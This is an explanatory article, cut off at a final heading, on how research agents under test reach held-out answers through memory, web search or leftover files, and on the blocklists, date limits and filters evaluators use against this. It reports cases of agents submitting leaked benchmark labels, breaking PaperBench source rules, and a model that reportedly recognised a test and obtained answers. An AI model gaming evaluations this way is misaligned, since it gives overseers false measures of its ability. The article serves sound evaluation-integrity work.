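# Restricting What Research Agents Can Read When They Are Tested Against Held-Out Results

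## What a held-out result is and how an agent can find it

A research agent is a language model that searches, reads and runs code over many steps, then reports a finding. A common way to test one is to give it a question that human researchers have already answered, withhold their answer, and see how close the agent comes to it. Suppose the question is whether a certain treatment prevents strokes. A team of reviewers has gathered the clinical trials, pooled their results and published a conclusion, and the evaluator wants to know whether the agent would reach the same conclusion from the same trials. But the review is online, and the agent finds it with a search and repeats its conclusion. The answer is correct, but the evaluator has learned very little about whether the agent can weigh evidence.

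The reviewers' conclusion is the held-out result, an existing finding that the evaluator keeps from the agent so that the agent's answer can be scored against it. Other people may be free to read it. The scorer usually works from a reference answer, which restates the finding in a form that answers can be checked against, such as a number, a ranking or a list of facts. For a medical review, the reference answer might give the direction of the effect, its size, and how certain the reviewers were.

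*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) measured almost exactly this case. Its 65 questions came from 50 systematic reviews of medical evidence that the organisation Cochrane published between July and October 2026. Four agents searched two databases of medical papers, and a language model graded their answers from 0 to 1. When nothing blocked access to the review, the agents retrieved it in 83% to 87% of runs. They retrieved only about 4% to 6% of the works in its reference list, which suggests they did little reviewing of their own. Of the answers from runs that read the review, 2.3% failed (scored below 0.6), compared with 29.8% from runs that never retrieved it. Harder questions could explain part of that gap, because the study did not assign which runs would read the review. They probably don't explain most of it, since on the 42 questions where some runs read the review and others did not,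 reading it was associated with a score 0.317 higher.

Gumus then hid the review and set an earlier cutoff date for the search tools. On the 40 questions used for this comparison, the agents' mean scores fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57. Part of the drop occurred because 43 of the 160 runs hit a message limit before submitting anything. Doubling the limit for three of the agents, on the questions where any agent had run out of messages, recovered some of the loss, but most of it remained.

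A doctor who asked an agent the question would want it to find the review, and Gumus calls this desirable behaviour. It is a problem only when the test is meant to measure how well the agent synthesises evidence, because finding a review is a different skill.

### Three routes to the answer

If the training data contained the review, or a news story about it, the model may reproduce the conclusion without searching. This is memory leakage, and restricting what the agent reads during the test cannot remove it. It can happen even if the model never saw the test question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) traces how ordinary text written after an event carries information about the outcome into the training data.

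A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie work this out for forecasts, which evaluators often grade by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Suppose memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the value the model would otherwise have given toward the outcome. The error is then (1 − *w*) times what it would have been without the memory, and the squared penalty is (1 − *w*)² times what it would have been. At *w* = 0.5 the penalty drops to a quarter, so a model that half remembers the outcome gets three quarters of the benefit of remembering it perfectly, provided that the memory moves the forecast in the right direction.

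In the stroke example, the agent can reach the answer by searching during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides web search into two steps. The agent submits a query and receives a ranked list of links with short snippets, then opens some of the pages and extracts what it needs. Search-time leakage occurs when the agent reads the answer, or text derived from it, at either step. Some papers use the term "search-time contamination" more narrowly. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), which reports public copies of test sets for roughly 3% of questions on some benchmarks, restricts the term to clues derived from the test set itself. That definition excludes a Cochrane review from which the test was derived, even though the review gives away the answer just as completely.

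The answer can also be in the test environment, meaning the computer and files that the evaluator gives the agent. The standard example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real past faults in open-source programs. Programmers have already fixed these faults, and a code repository keeps a history of its changes. If the agent's copy includes history from after the date of the fault, it also contains the fix, which nobody repairing the fault at the time could have consulted.

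Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, and define it as the case where a model "accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to an evaluation task". They wrote in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI treats access as improper when the information goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what the agent would have in the real setting that the task imitates. Solution contamination includes answers found through web search or in leftover files, but not those learned from training data. It can affect even a task written after the model's release, when memory leakage is impossible. The model does not have to break a rule knowingly. The *Background* to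 the same work, from NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs, explains that a measurement goes wrong when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent.

In CAISI's records, one model, Claude Opus 4, viewed later entries in a repository's history, but CAISI found no case of a model viewing the fix there for the fault it was working on. Tasks that leave the answer within reach are common enough that developers now test how models handle them. Anthropic (2026) gives its models programming tasks in which, for example, a newer version of the software already contains the fix, and measures how often a model uses such an answer without telling the user. Research tasks have the same weakness wherever the evaluator supplies the data, because a folder that still contains the original authors' finished tables reveals their finding.

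### Two cutoffs

Evaluators use one date to guard against an agent remembering a held-out result and another to guard against it finding the result by searching. The knowledge cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends, according to its developer, who sets that date when training the model. The search cutoff is the latest date of any document the agent may read in a test. The evaluator chooses the search cutoff and can change it for each question.

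A fair test needs a held-out result that is later than both the model's training cutoff and the cutoff on what the agent may read. If a model's training data ends in January 2026, the model cannot have memorised a review published in August 2026, but an agent with open search can look it up. If the review instead came out in 2023 and the agent may read nothing later than 2022, searching won't reveal the conclusion, but the same model may have learned it in training. In Zhang and Stadie's formulation of the memory problem, if a forecast may use information up to a date *t*₀ and the model's training data runs to a later date *T*, a question can leak whenever its answer became known after *t*₀ and no later than *T*.

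Evaluators have to judge how long before the result to set the search cutoff. Gumus set it at the date when the reviewers ran their own literature search, well before publication, so the agent has roughly the evidence they had.

The knowledge cutoff is harder to determine. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish it to warn users about outdated answers, not as a guarantee for testers. It may describe only the main body of training text, while data from later stages of training adds a little newer information. Anthropic's *Models overview* refers to both a reliable-knowledge cutoff and a training-data cutoff, and the training-data cutoff is the relevant one for leakage.

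Paleka and colleagues recommend using a model's release date as a strict upper bound on the dates of its training data, since the weights normally stay fixed after release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 for both cutoffs and 9 June 2026 for the release, so even by the release date, the model could not have trained on any of Gumus's reviews, the first of which appeared on 2 July. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, so for the July and August reviews an evaluator would have to rely on its stated cutoff. Because a question may be suitable for testing one model but not another, *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, checks dates for each pairing of a model with a question. If a pairing fails the check, *WorldReasoner* drops it but keeps the question for other models.

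Even a model's release date is an imperfect cutoff for what it has read, because developers give their products standing instructions that can contain recent news. Willison (2026) reproduces a passage from the instructions for Claude Opus 5 that describes events of June and July 2026 and states that they fall after the model's training data. An evaluator who tests the product rather than the bare model gets such instructions with it.

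Asking a model whether it already knows a held-out result does not help much. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions on dated US economic facts, with controls that held accuracy from guessing to about 27%. GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. It was right on 61% of the questions it had marked as unknown. Telling it to assume an earlier date and answer accordingly cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy.

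A more useful check is to run the same task with no tools, with restricted search, and with open search, where the agent may read anything. A high no-tools score on questions from before the knowledge cutoff is a warning sign, though some of it may come from honest inference. A recent publication date also doesn't guarantee that a conclusion is new. Many Cochrane reviews update older ones, and all four of Gumus's agents scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher on reviews whose earlier version had reached the same conclusion than on reviews with no earlier version.

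### Barriers

Most of the barriers that evaluators build are meant to stop the agent from finding the answer by searching. A blocklist bars the agent from named sources, so it fails on any copy of the answer that the evaluator did not think of. An allowlist lets the agent read only named sources, which is much stricter but also blocks useful material that nobody thought to list.

A date limit removes documents dated after the search cutoff, but a web page can keep its old date after an update. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a second stage to catch such pages, in which a language model checks the text of the remaining documents for signs of later information. This check is a content filter, meaning software that inspects search results and pages and removes those that may reveal the answer.

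A fixed corpus replaces the live web with a stored collection of documents that is identical for every agent and that the evaluator can inspect beforehand. The last option is to use answers that are not yet published, such as forthcoming laboratory results or the outcomes of future events, so that a search cannot find them. Paleka and colleagues regard waiting for the outcome as the gold standard in forecasting, but the wait can last months or years.

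Blocking search does not keep an agent from finding answers in the test environment's own files, so the evaluator has to clean those up. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists the obvious steps: delete leftover files, remove repository histories, and correct configuration files that contain the answer. CAISI also decided to run its coding tests fully offline. Its cybersecurity tests allow package installation and access to an allowlist of sites, because agents had legitimate reasons to go online, such as installing software and reading documentation.

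### Precision and recall of a filter

Precision and recall measure how accurately a content filter removes pages that leak the answer. Precision is the share of removed pages that leaked the answer, and recall is the share of leaking pages that the filter removed. Suppose an agent's searches return 1,000 pages, 50 of which leak the answer, and the filter removes 60 pages, including 48 of the leaking ones. Its precision is 48/60, or 80%, because it removed 12 harmless pages, and its recall is 48/50, or 96%, because it missed two leaking pages.

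Without those twelve pages, the agent has less evidence. It can often find the same trial described elsewhere, and if it cannot, its score comes out somewhat too low. A missed leak is usually worse, because a single page can contain the whole answer and turn the task back into a lookup. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) filter the open web around Cochrane reviews in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* and treat missed leaks as the more critical error for this reason. The risk is greater in long tasks. If an agent finds ten leaking pages in one task and the filter misses each with an independent probability of 4%, at least one gets through about a third of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34).

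Removing anything doubtful can raise an agent's score as well as lower it, so an evaluator who does this can't assume that the scores err on the low side. Paleka and colleagues consider a news article that its publisher later updated with the outcome of an event. The original version may have pointed the wrong way and might have misled a forecaster who read it at the time. Because the filter removes the whole page, the agent never sees the misleading report.

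## Question benchmarks taken with open web search

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with short reference answers. Its makers usually publish both so anyone can run the test and grade the results. An agent with open search can therefore come across the published answers during the test.

### Agents that found the dataset

Han and colleagues measured how often this happened on three benchmarks in mid-2025. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions written by experts in more than a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. Perplexity lets testers block sites, allow only chosen sites or set a date limit, so the same questions could be rerun under different restrictions.

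A question counted as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page with the benchmark's name in its address from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions for each of the three agents, and the rate was 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. In one HLE run, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, compared it with the label in a third-party copy of the dataset, and submitted the label.

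The count misses copies of a question on blogs, in papers or on any other site. It could also include harmless pages, because the check for HLE looks only for the letters "hle", which also appear in "athlete". The rates depend on Perplexity's search tool as much as on the benchmarks. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

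On HLE, accuracy was up to 20 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, but the contaminated questions might have been easier. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the contaminated questions again, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence that the leak helped, since the questions are the same in both runs. On GPQA, Sonar Deep Research also did worse on contaminated questions once it lost access to the site, even though they had looked no easier than the others in the first comparison.

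Even if the 15% means percentage points, a drop of that size on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score by only about half a point. Blocking one site probably doesn't remove every leak, though. In another run, the agents could read only pages dated before the benchmark's release. They scored consistently lower on HLE and SimpleQA than with open search, so newer pages had raised their scores. Some of those pages may have contained copies or discussions of the questions, and others may just have been useful. Perplexity's date filter relies on page metadata, so it can let through newer pages that have no date.

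Many benchmark makers insert a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a file for exclusion from training data, and some require users to request access before downloading the file. Neither measure stops someone who has the file from uploading it again. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which the uploader had removed the canary string.

### What the agent read

An agent that retrieves a link to a dataset may not have seen the answer, because the page may hold only the questions or the agent may never open it. Wang and colleagues therefore separate search-time leakage into three levels of severity and detect each level differently.

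- **Benchmark metadata leakage** means that the search results include an address that points to the benchmark, or to a site that often hosts such material. Software compares each address with a list of patterns. The list is broad and includes words such as "quiz", "question" and "test", so an ordinary page about a blood test could match.
- **Question-context leakage** means that the agent retrieves the question's exact wording, or the passage from which someone wrote it, without the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
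- **Explicit answer leakage** means that the page contains both the question and its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges this. Its instructions tell it to reject similar questions with different details, as well as pages that merely help a reader deduce the answer.

When people checked the answer detector on 160 questions from one benchmark, its precision was 100% and its recall 83%, so it missed about one leak in six. It would also classify a Cochrane review as legitimate reading, because the review does not quote the evaluator's question.

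In the main experiment, Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every query and page, attempted 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. Leakage varied widely between benchmarks. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for 507 of 2,089 questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, but for only 23 of 2,450 in the newer MedXpertQA. Exam-preparation sites have had years to copy the older questions.

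Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%. The figure appears to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in HLE, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without metadata leakage. Comparing these scores assumes that the questions with and without leakage are equally hard. Both groups are also small. The agent correctly answered 16 of the 77 questions without metadata leakage and 21 of the 72 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions. The agent got all three right, which raised its score by at most about two percentage points.

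MedMCQA had many more leaks, with explicit answers found for 507 questions. Excluding those questions lowers the agent's accuracy from about 87% to about 85%. Metadata leakage, however, was associated with lower accuracy on MedMCQA and one other benchmark, probably because agents search longer on hard questions and so find more of these sites.

### Following a leak through a run

To see how a leak changes the course of a run, Wang and colleagues used Cox regression, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. A turn of the agent's search takes the place of a day, and the event is a correct answer instead of a death. At each turn, the method takes the runs that have not yet reached a correct answer and compares those that have already met a leak with those that have not. The model is

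h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here h(t) is the chance of reaching the correct answer at turn *t*, and h₀(t) is that chance when no leak has occurred. Each *x* stands for one level of leakage and changes from 0 to 1 once that level has occurred. The hazard ratio is exp(β). A ratio of 2 means that a run is twice as likely to reach the correct answer at any given turn after the leak has occurred.

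For explicit answers, the hazard ratio was above 2 on all six benchmarks. It was 2.3 on MedMCQA, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.5. The highest value, 8.9 on the HLE questions, is too imprecise to be of much use, with an interval of 2.5 to 32. For metadata leakage, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks.

These ratios show only an association, and the regression does not adjust for question difficulty. A simpler approach is to compare the agent's answers just before and just after a leak. On MedMCQA, 19% of answers were correct at the turn when the agent retrieved an explicit answer, and 79% were correct one turn later. Part of that increase may come from agents that had not yet stated an answer, since the study counted those turns as wrong. But after metadata leakage, accuracy fell from 28% to 17%.

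A narrower search tool prevents only some leaks. Valyu, a commercial agent that draws on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no answer leaks on 100 MedQA questions, which come from US medical licensing exams. On 100 PubMedQA questions, which were written from PubMed abstracts, it had leaks on 65, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 78%). Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same isolated collection, as in BrowseComp-Plus. Valyu's results suggest that evaluators would still have to check whether the questions came from documents in that collection.

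### Answers in papers and in other agents' records

BrowseComp was designed for agents that search the web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find, and an agent may need hundreds of searches to answer one. Searching that much also gives the agent many chances to find a page about the benchmark.

*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of five agents on BrowseComp. Software flagged any query or page request that pointed to a benchmark, and a language model then checked whether the retrieved text closely matched the question. A run counted as a leak only if both agreed. Leak rates ranged from 2.1% to 11.2% of tasks.

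The agents found some of the answers in research papers, which often print a benchmark question and its correct answer as a worked example. One paper also described how an earlier agent had reached the answer on its second attempt. Other answers came from records that researchers had published of their own tests. One agent opened evaluation logs that contained a previous agent's final answer, and another agent opened a different model's complete record for the question the agent was working on. Such a record can contain useful queries and evidence as well as the answer.

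Han and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, both ask developers to release their agents' full search records so that others can check for leaks. But if those records are on the open web, agents tested later can find them. Access controls would reduce the risk, although the reuploaded copies of HLE show how easily someone can undo them.

Reading a leaked answer does not always change the result. In one of the runs that Pang and colleagues describe, the agent had found the correct dates in independent sources before it searched for the benchmark. In another, the agent found a report of a spelling mistake in one of BrowseComp's answers and repeated the corrected answer in its reasoning, but still failed the question.

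### A developer's correction of its own scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company rechecked its BrowseComp results that March with a better detector. In the multi-agent setup, where one model divides the work among several others, the detector flagged 11 of the 1,266 problems (0.87%) because the model had solved them in an unintended way. Anthropic updated its blocklist and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

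In the best single-agent setup, the new detector flagged three problems (0.24% of the total) that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked these as wrong without running them again, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, in two cases the model recognised the test and obtained the answers.

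Both scores fell by 0.24 points, even though one correction involved 11 problems and the other only three. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the multi-agent score would have been 85.94%. Rerunning the problems gives a better estimate of what the model can do, because it could evidently solve most of them without the leak. Marking them wrong avoids the rerun but gives a score that is, if anything, too low.

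The single-agent figure covers only the problems that the earlier detector had missed, so comparing it with the multi-agent figure doesn't show that multi-agent systems are nearly four times as likely to find leaked answers. The difference is much smaller for the related model Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic reports 11 flagged problems in the multi-agent setup and nine additional ones in the single-agent setup.

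For HLE, Anthropic had used a blocklist from the start. Its 27 patterns cover Hugging Face, several sites where students share coursework, individual papers, a discussion thread and a post on X. A second model read every transcript for signs that the agent had retrieved an answer from a page about HLE, and people reviewed the transcripts it flagged. A later version of this check found three more cases, and the score dropped from 53.1% to 53.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, still includes a blocklist for HLE.

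### How much leaked answers raise a score

A simple formula relates the number of leaks to the error in the score. Let *a* be the agent's true accuracy, meaning the share of tasks it would solve if it could not reach any leaked answers. Let *c* be the share of tasks with an answer within reach, and *q* the chance that the agent finds and uses such an answer. The agent then uses a leaked answer on a share *cq* of the tasks and gets all of them right. On the remaining 1 − *cq* it performs as usual, with accuracy *a*. Adding the two parts gives

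observed accuracy = cq + (1 − cq)·a = a + c·q·(1 − a)

The factor (1 − *a*) is needed because a leaked answer raises the score only on tasks the agent would otherwise have failed. Suppose the agent's true accuracy is 0.40, 10% of the tasks have a reachable answer, and the agent uses that answer 80% of the time. The observed accuracy is 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.448, so leakage adds 4.8 percentage points.

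The formula assumes that tasks with leaked answers are as hard as the rest. If the agent would otherwise have solved only 20% of the tasks on which it used a leak, the gain would be 0.08 × 0.80, or 6.4 points. At 70%, it would be 2.4 points. The formula also assumes that a leaked answer always leads to a correct one.

Pang and colleagues ran the agents with open access and with leaking pages blocked, so both assumptions can be checked against their data. The last column of this table gives the formula's result when *cq* is each agent's measured leak rate and *a* is its overall accuracy with blocking.

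| Agent | Tasks with a leak | Accuracy on those tasks, open | Accuracy on those tasks, blocked | Accuracy on all tasks, blocked | Actual fall in overall score | Fall given by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 58.3% | 5.1 points | 4.7 points |
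| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 2.7 points | 3.2 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 69.6% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |

The assumption of equal difficulty does not hold. With the leaks blocked, Agents-A1 solved 46.5% of its leaked tasks and 58.3% of all tasks, so the leaked ones were harder for it. For Apodex-mini they were easier. A leak also did not guarantee success, since the agents still failed between 8% and 22% of the leaked tasks with open access. The formula is roughly right about the size of the effect for three of the agents but greatly overstates it for Apodex-mini and BigBang-V1. Some of the differences are noise. Apodex-mini had only about 42 leaked tasks, and its accuracy on them fell by the equivalent of two tasks. The blocking rules also covered GitHub repositories, so an agent could have lost some legitimate evidence along with the leaks.

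### Small averages and large effects

A modest error in the overall score can hide a large error on the leaked tasks. In the worked example, the entire 4.8-point gain comes from the 8% of tasks on which the agent uses a leaked answer, where accuracy rises from 40% to 100%. Agents-A1 showed the same pattern. Under blocking, its overall score fell by 5 points, while its accuracy on the leaked tasks fell by 45 points.

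This error may be tolerable to an evaluator who wants only a rough overall score, but it matters far more to someone who studies individual tasks to learn what kinds of problem an agent can solve, especially if the leaks cluster in one subject. It also affects comparisons between agents, because some find more leaks than others. Apodex-mini led Agents-A1 on BrowseComp by 0.8 points with open access and by 5.8 points with the leaks blocked. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 beat the company's o4-mini by just 2.2% on HLE.

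A high leak rate can also have almost no effect on the score if the agent already answers nearly every question correctly without search. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. The formula gives 0.97 + 0.60 × 0.03, or about 0.99.

The value of *a* includes any benefit from memory leakage, which may help explain Gemini's 97% without search. On BrowseComp, memory leakage may be a bigger problem than search-time leakage. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that agents answered up to 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions with no tools. With tools, more than half of their queries came from the model's own guesses rather than from leads in retrieved pages. An agent that works this way is largely checking an answer it has already guessed. The same paper introduces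 new questions on which every agent scored below 2% without tools. With search, agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on these than on BrowseComp, although the new questions may also be harder for other reasons.

For most of these benchmarks, *cq* is small because the agent happens to find answers to only a few of the questions. It can be much larger for a test built from published research. With Gumus's Cochrane reviews and open search, *cq* would be about 0.85, and an agent whose true accuracy is 0.40 would score 0.91.

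## Lists of forbidden sources in PaperBench, First Proof and a finance reanalysis

A blocklist is the least restrictive barrier because it leaves most of the web open. Anthropic used one blocklist for all of HLE, but a test built from published research needs a separate list for each paper or problem, because each answer appears in different places. The evaluator can enforce the list by searching the agent's logs after the run, having a person approve each page before the agent reads it, or writing the rule into the prompt, which takes the least effort.

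### What the lists withhold

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent receives the full paper, with clarifications from its authors, and must write code that reproduces the results. The grading scheme, which the papers' authors helped write, breaks the 20 replications into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. The evaluator holds out the authors' code, since the agent can already read the findings in the paper. Each paper has a blocklist that contains the authors' code repository and any other replications online. An agent could still copy the published numbers into its output files, so Starace and colleagues run the submitted code on a fresh machine and grade what it produces there.

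First Proof is a set of research problems from expert mathematicians, released in two batches of ten. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it in *RMA* to test a system in which a Claude model drafts a proof, lists its gaps and repairs them over several rounds. Solutions and other systems' attempts were already public, so the proofs had to be withheld from the system. Mathematicians who did not know which system had written each proof accepted eight of the ten proofs in each batch.

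In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents reanalyse 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event, such as a change in the law, that affects some firms and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. The agents reproduced each paper's main estimate where they could, then estimated the same effect under many other defensible combinations of analysis choices (192 for the median paper). They reproduced 42% of the main estimates that claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, a quarter of the combinations gave an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10.

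The finance agents may read the paper they are analysing, but not anyone else's critique, replication or reanalysis of it. Each paper has between 6 and 49 prohibited sources. Without this rule, an agent could pick the analyses in which earlier critics had found that the result does not hold.

PaperBench forbids agents from using the original authors' code because it tests whether an agent can write the code from scratch. Gao and Xiao instead have one of their agents start by looking for the original authors' data and code, because they want the most faithful reconstruction they can get before they vary it. The agents reproduced 15 of the 18 main estimates (83%) for which they had this material, compared with 39% of the rest.

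### Searching the logs after the run

Starace and colleagues let the agents browse and checked their logs afterwards. A program searched each log for blocklisted addresses and saved a few lines of context around each match. A person then decided whether the agent had used the source or only come across its address. The team found 10 violations in 646 runs (1.5%) and set the scores of those runs to zero.

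Violations were rare overall, but their rate varied widely by model and task. According to the results tables, Gemini 2.0 Flash committed six of the ten, breaking the rule in about 10% of its 59 scored runs. DeepSeek-R1 committed three and GPT-4o one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had none in 120 runs. Two of the 20 papers, both about reinforcement learning, accounted for six of the ten violations.

Setting a score to zero instead of rerunning the attempt is a harsh correction, but it probably made little difference here. On the four papers where Gemini broke the rule, its remaining runs scored 4.7% or less.

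A more serious problem is that the log search uses the same list as the rule. If someone had posted the authors' code at an address missing from the list, an agent could have used it and the search would have missed it, so the ten cases it did find are a minimum.

One advantage of a blocklist is that people can follow it too. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning. They could work however they liked, even with AI assistants, as long as they avoided the blocklisted sites. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Restricting people to a fixed corpus would have made this comparison less like ordinary research.

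### Approving each page before the agent reads it

Zhao and colleagues used software to control what the model could reach on their computer. Each call to the model starts a new conversation, so no dialogue carries over from other runs. The model can use only web search, page retrieval, file reading and a few commands for typesetting a proof. It works inside the project's folder, which also holds solutions from earlier runs, so a separate rule blocks the solution folders and overrides the general permission to read files.

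None of this stops the model from finding a solution online, so a human reviewer compared every page with the problem before its content reached the agent, and rejected any that contained, summarised or pointed to a known solution. This ruled out official solution pages, preprints containing a solution, forum posts, mirrors, and secondary sources that revealed the strategy of the proof.

They decided against relying on a list of blocked domains because an otherwise acceptable site may have a page about the problem under test. A preprint server, for example, can host both the theorems that an agent needs and a paper with the solution, so blocking the server would also block the theorems. A reviewer can tell the theorems from the solution, and can also recognise a solution at an address that nobody has listed.

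Some of the reviewer's decisions require judgement, though. A page describing a standard technique that happens to be the key to the problem could count as background or as a hint. Zhao and colleagues report that no page revealing a reference solution got through, and they kept records of the addresses so that others could audit the process. But in describing the controls, they do not say how many pages the reviewer rejected or mention a second reviewer, so readers cannot estimate the precision or recall of the screening. Approving pages also does not determine what the agent sees before it opens them, in the snippets that come with search results.

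Reviewing every page is feasible for 20 problems, but the work grows quickly as problems are added. For a separate experiment on 30 solved research questions, Zhao and colleagues instead discarded any search result that led to the paper that posed the question or to a paper listed as evidence of its solution. The exclusion covered every preprint version, the publisher's pages, and copies on indexing and mirror sites. They also discarded results that quoted the question.

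Zhao and colleagues rely on dates to rule out memory leakage on First Proof, since both batches appeared after the stated training cutoffs of the models that attempted them. Leakage is harder to rule out on PaperBench because the original code for almost all of its papers is online. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for this to have affected the models of the time, but warned that it could affect later ones. A model trained on data up to January 2026 could have learned from about a year and a half of code and discussion published since the conference.

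### Rules in the prompt

In the finance study, every prompt ends with the rules on what the agent may read. These rules can allow an agent to use only part of a document, whereas software that blocks addresses must allow or block the whole document. For example, some reanalyses of finance papers also record when each state adopted a law. The agents that build and review the data may consult these reanalyses for the dates and coding but must ignore the rest.

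However, the rule works only if the agent follows it. Gao and Xiao describe eight automatic checks of the files that the agents produce, such as whether the set of analyses is complete and whether the reproduced estimate is close to the published one. None of these checks tests what an agent has read, and Gao and Xiao report no search of the logs for prohibited sources. They did examine transcripts from ten runs to confirm which models had done the work, so they could have done a search like PaperBench's on at least those runs.

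Having a person approve every page would have been impractical. In the runs for which Gao and Xiao report counts, the median paper needed about 20 agents, not counting those that only ran scripts. At that rate, 324 papers would need about 6,500 agents. Searching the agents' logs for the prohibited titles and addresses would have taken far less work, and would at least have shown how often agents openly broke the rule.

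It is also hard to predict which way a violation would bias the results. A finance agent that read a critique might favour analyses in which the published effect disappears, making the paper look less robust. If it read the original authors' reply, it might favour analyses in which the effect remains.

The prompt also tells agents not to rely on outside critiques, but an agent may have learned about one in training. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the training data probably includes most of the papers and critiques of some of them, and that they cannot tell whether an agent is recalling a paper or analysing it afresh. Qian and colleagues achieved little by telling a model to assume an earlier date, so an instruction is unlikely to solve this problem.

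### Copies that nobody listed

Even a strictly enforced blocklist does not block copies that are missing from it. The same result may appear in a preprint, on a mirror site, in a recorded talk, or in the introduction to a later paper. Gao and Xiao's longest blocklist has 49 entries, but they found 4,863 papers connected by citation to their starting papers, and any of these could summarise a critique in a sentence.

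A document can also be forbidden for one task and essential for another. A 2018 article by Karpoff and Wittry on state takeover laws is among the 324 papers, so the agents assigned to it have to read it. But Gao and Xiao also cite it as an earlier critique of research in this area, so agents working on the other 30 papers about those laws should not have access to it.

A missing entry matters more when a short text is enough to give the answer away. A list suits PaperBench fairly well because the agent needs a large amount of working code, which probably exists in only a few places. A talk about the paper gives away little, since the agent already has the paper. For a hard proof, a forum post that names the key idea may be enough, and a finance critique can be even shorter ("the effect disappears with a different comparison group"). Such short leaks can appear almost anywhere, which is a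 good reason to have someone read the pages.

Software can close some of the gaps. BioStudyBench, which tests agents on new medical studies, blocks papers by their identifiers, and SciConBench, which Jung and colleagues built from Cochrane reviews, filters by title. Both methods can catch a copy at an unexpected address, but a paraphrase in another paper may contain neither. A person or a model has to read the text to catch that, which is how Anthropic found HLE leaks that its blocklist had missed.

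The argument for accepting these gaps is that a list leaves most of the literature available. Agents in PaperBench need to download software and datasets, and Starace and colleagues recommend giving them credentials for Hugging Face, a site that Han and colleagues blocked entirely. Blocking it in PaperBench would have removed legitimate materials along with any leaks.

There is also some evidence that access to the literature helps with proofs. In the experiment on 30 solved questions, removing RMA's structured literature search lowered its score from 8.5 to 4.2 out of 10. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the reduced version only once per question, and one of the language models that graded the proofs also powers RMA. Other parts of the system could still search the web, so the result shows the value of organised literature search, not the effect of taking an agent offline.

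Some tasks need the web much less. Without web access, RMA produced computer-checked proofs for 213 of a sample of 300 mathematical statements that people had already proved. Some of those proofs may have come from the model's training data. Still, when agents can do this well offline, an evaluator gains little by allowing web access and trying to list every source that contains the answer.

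## Date-limited web search in tests of forecasting

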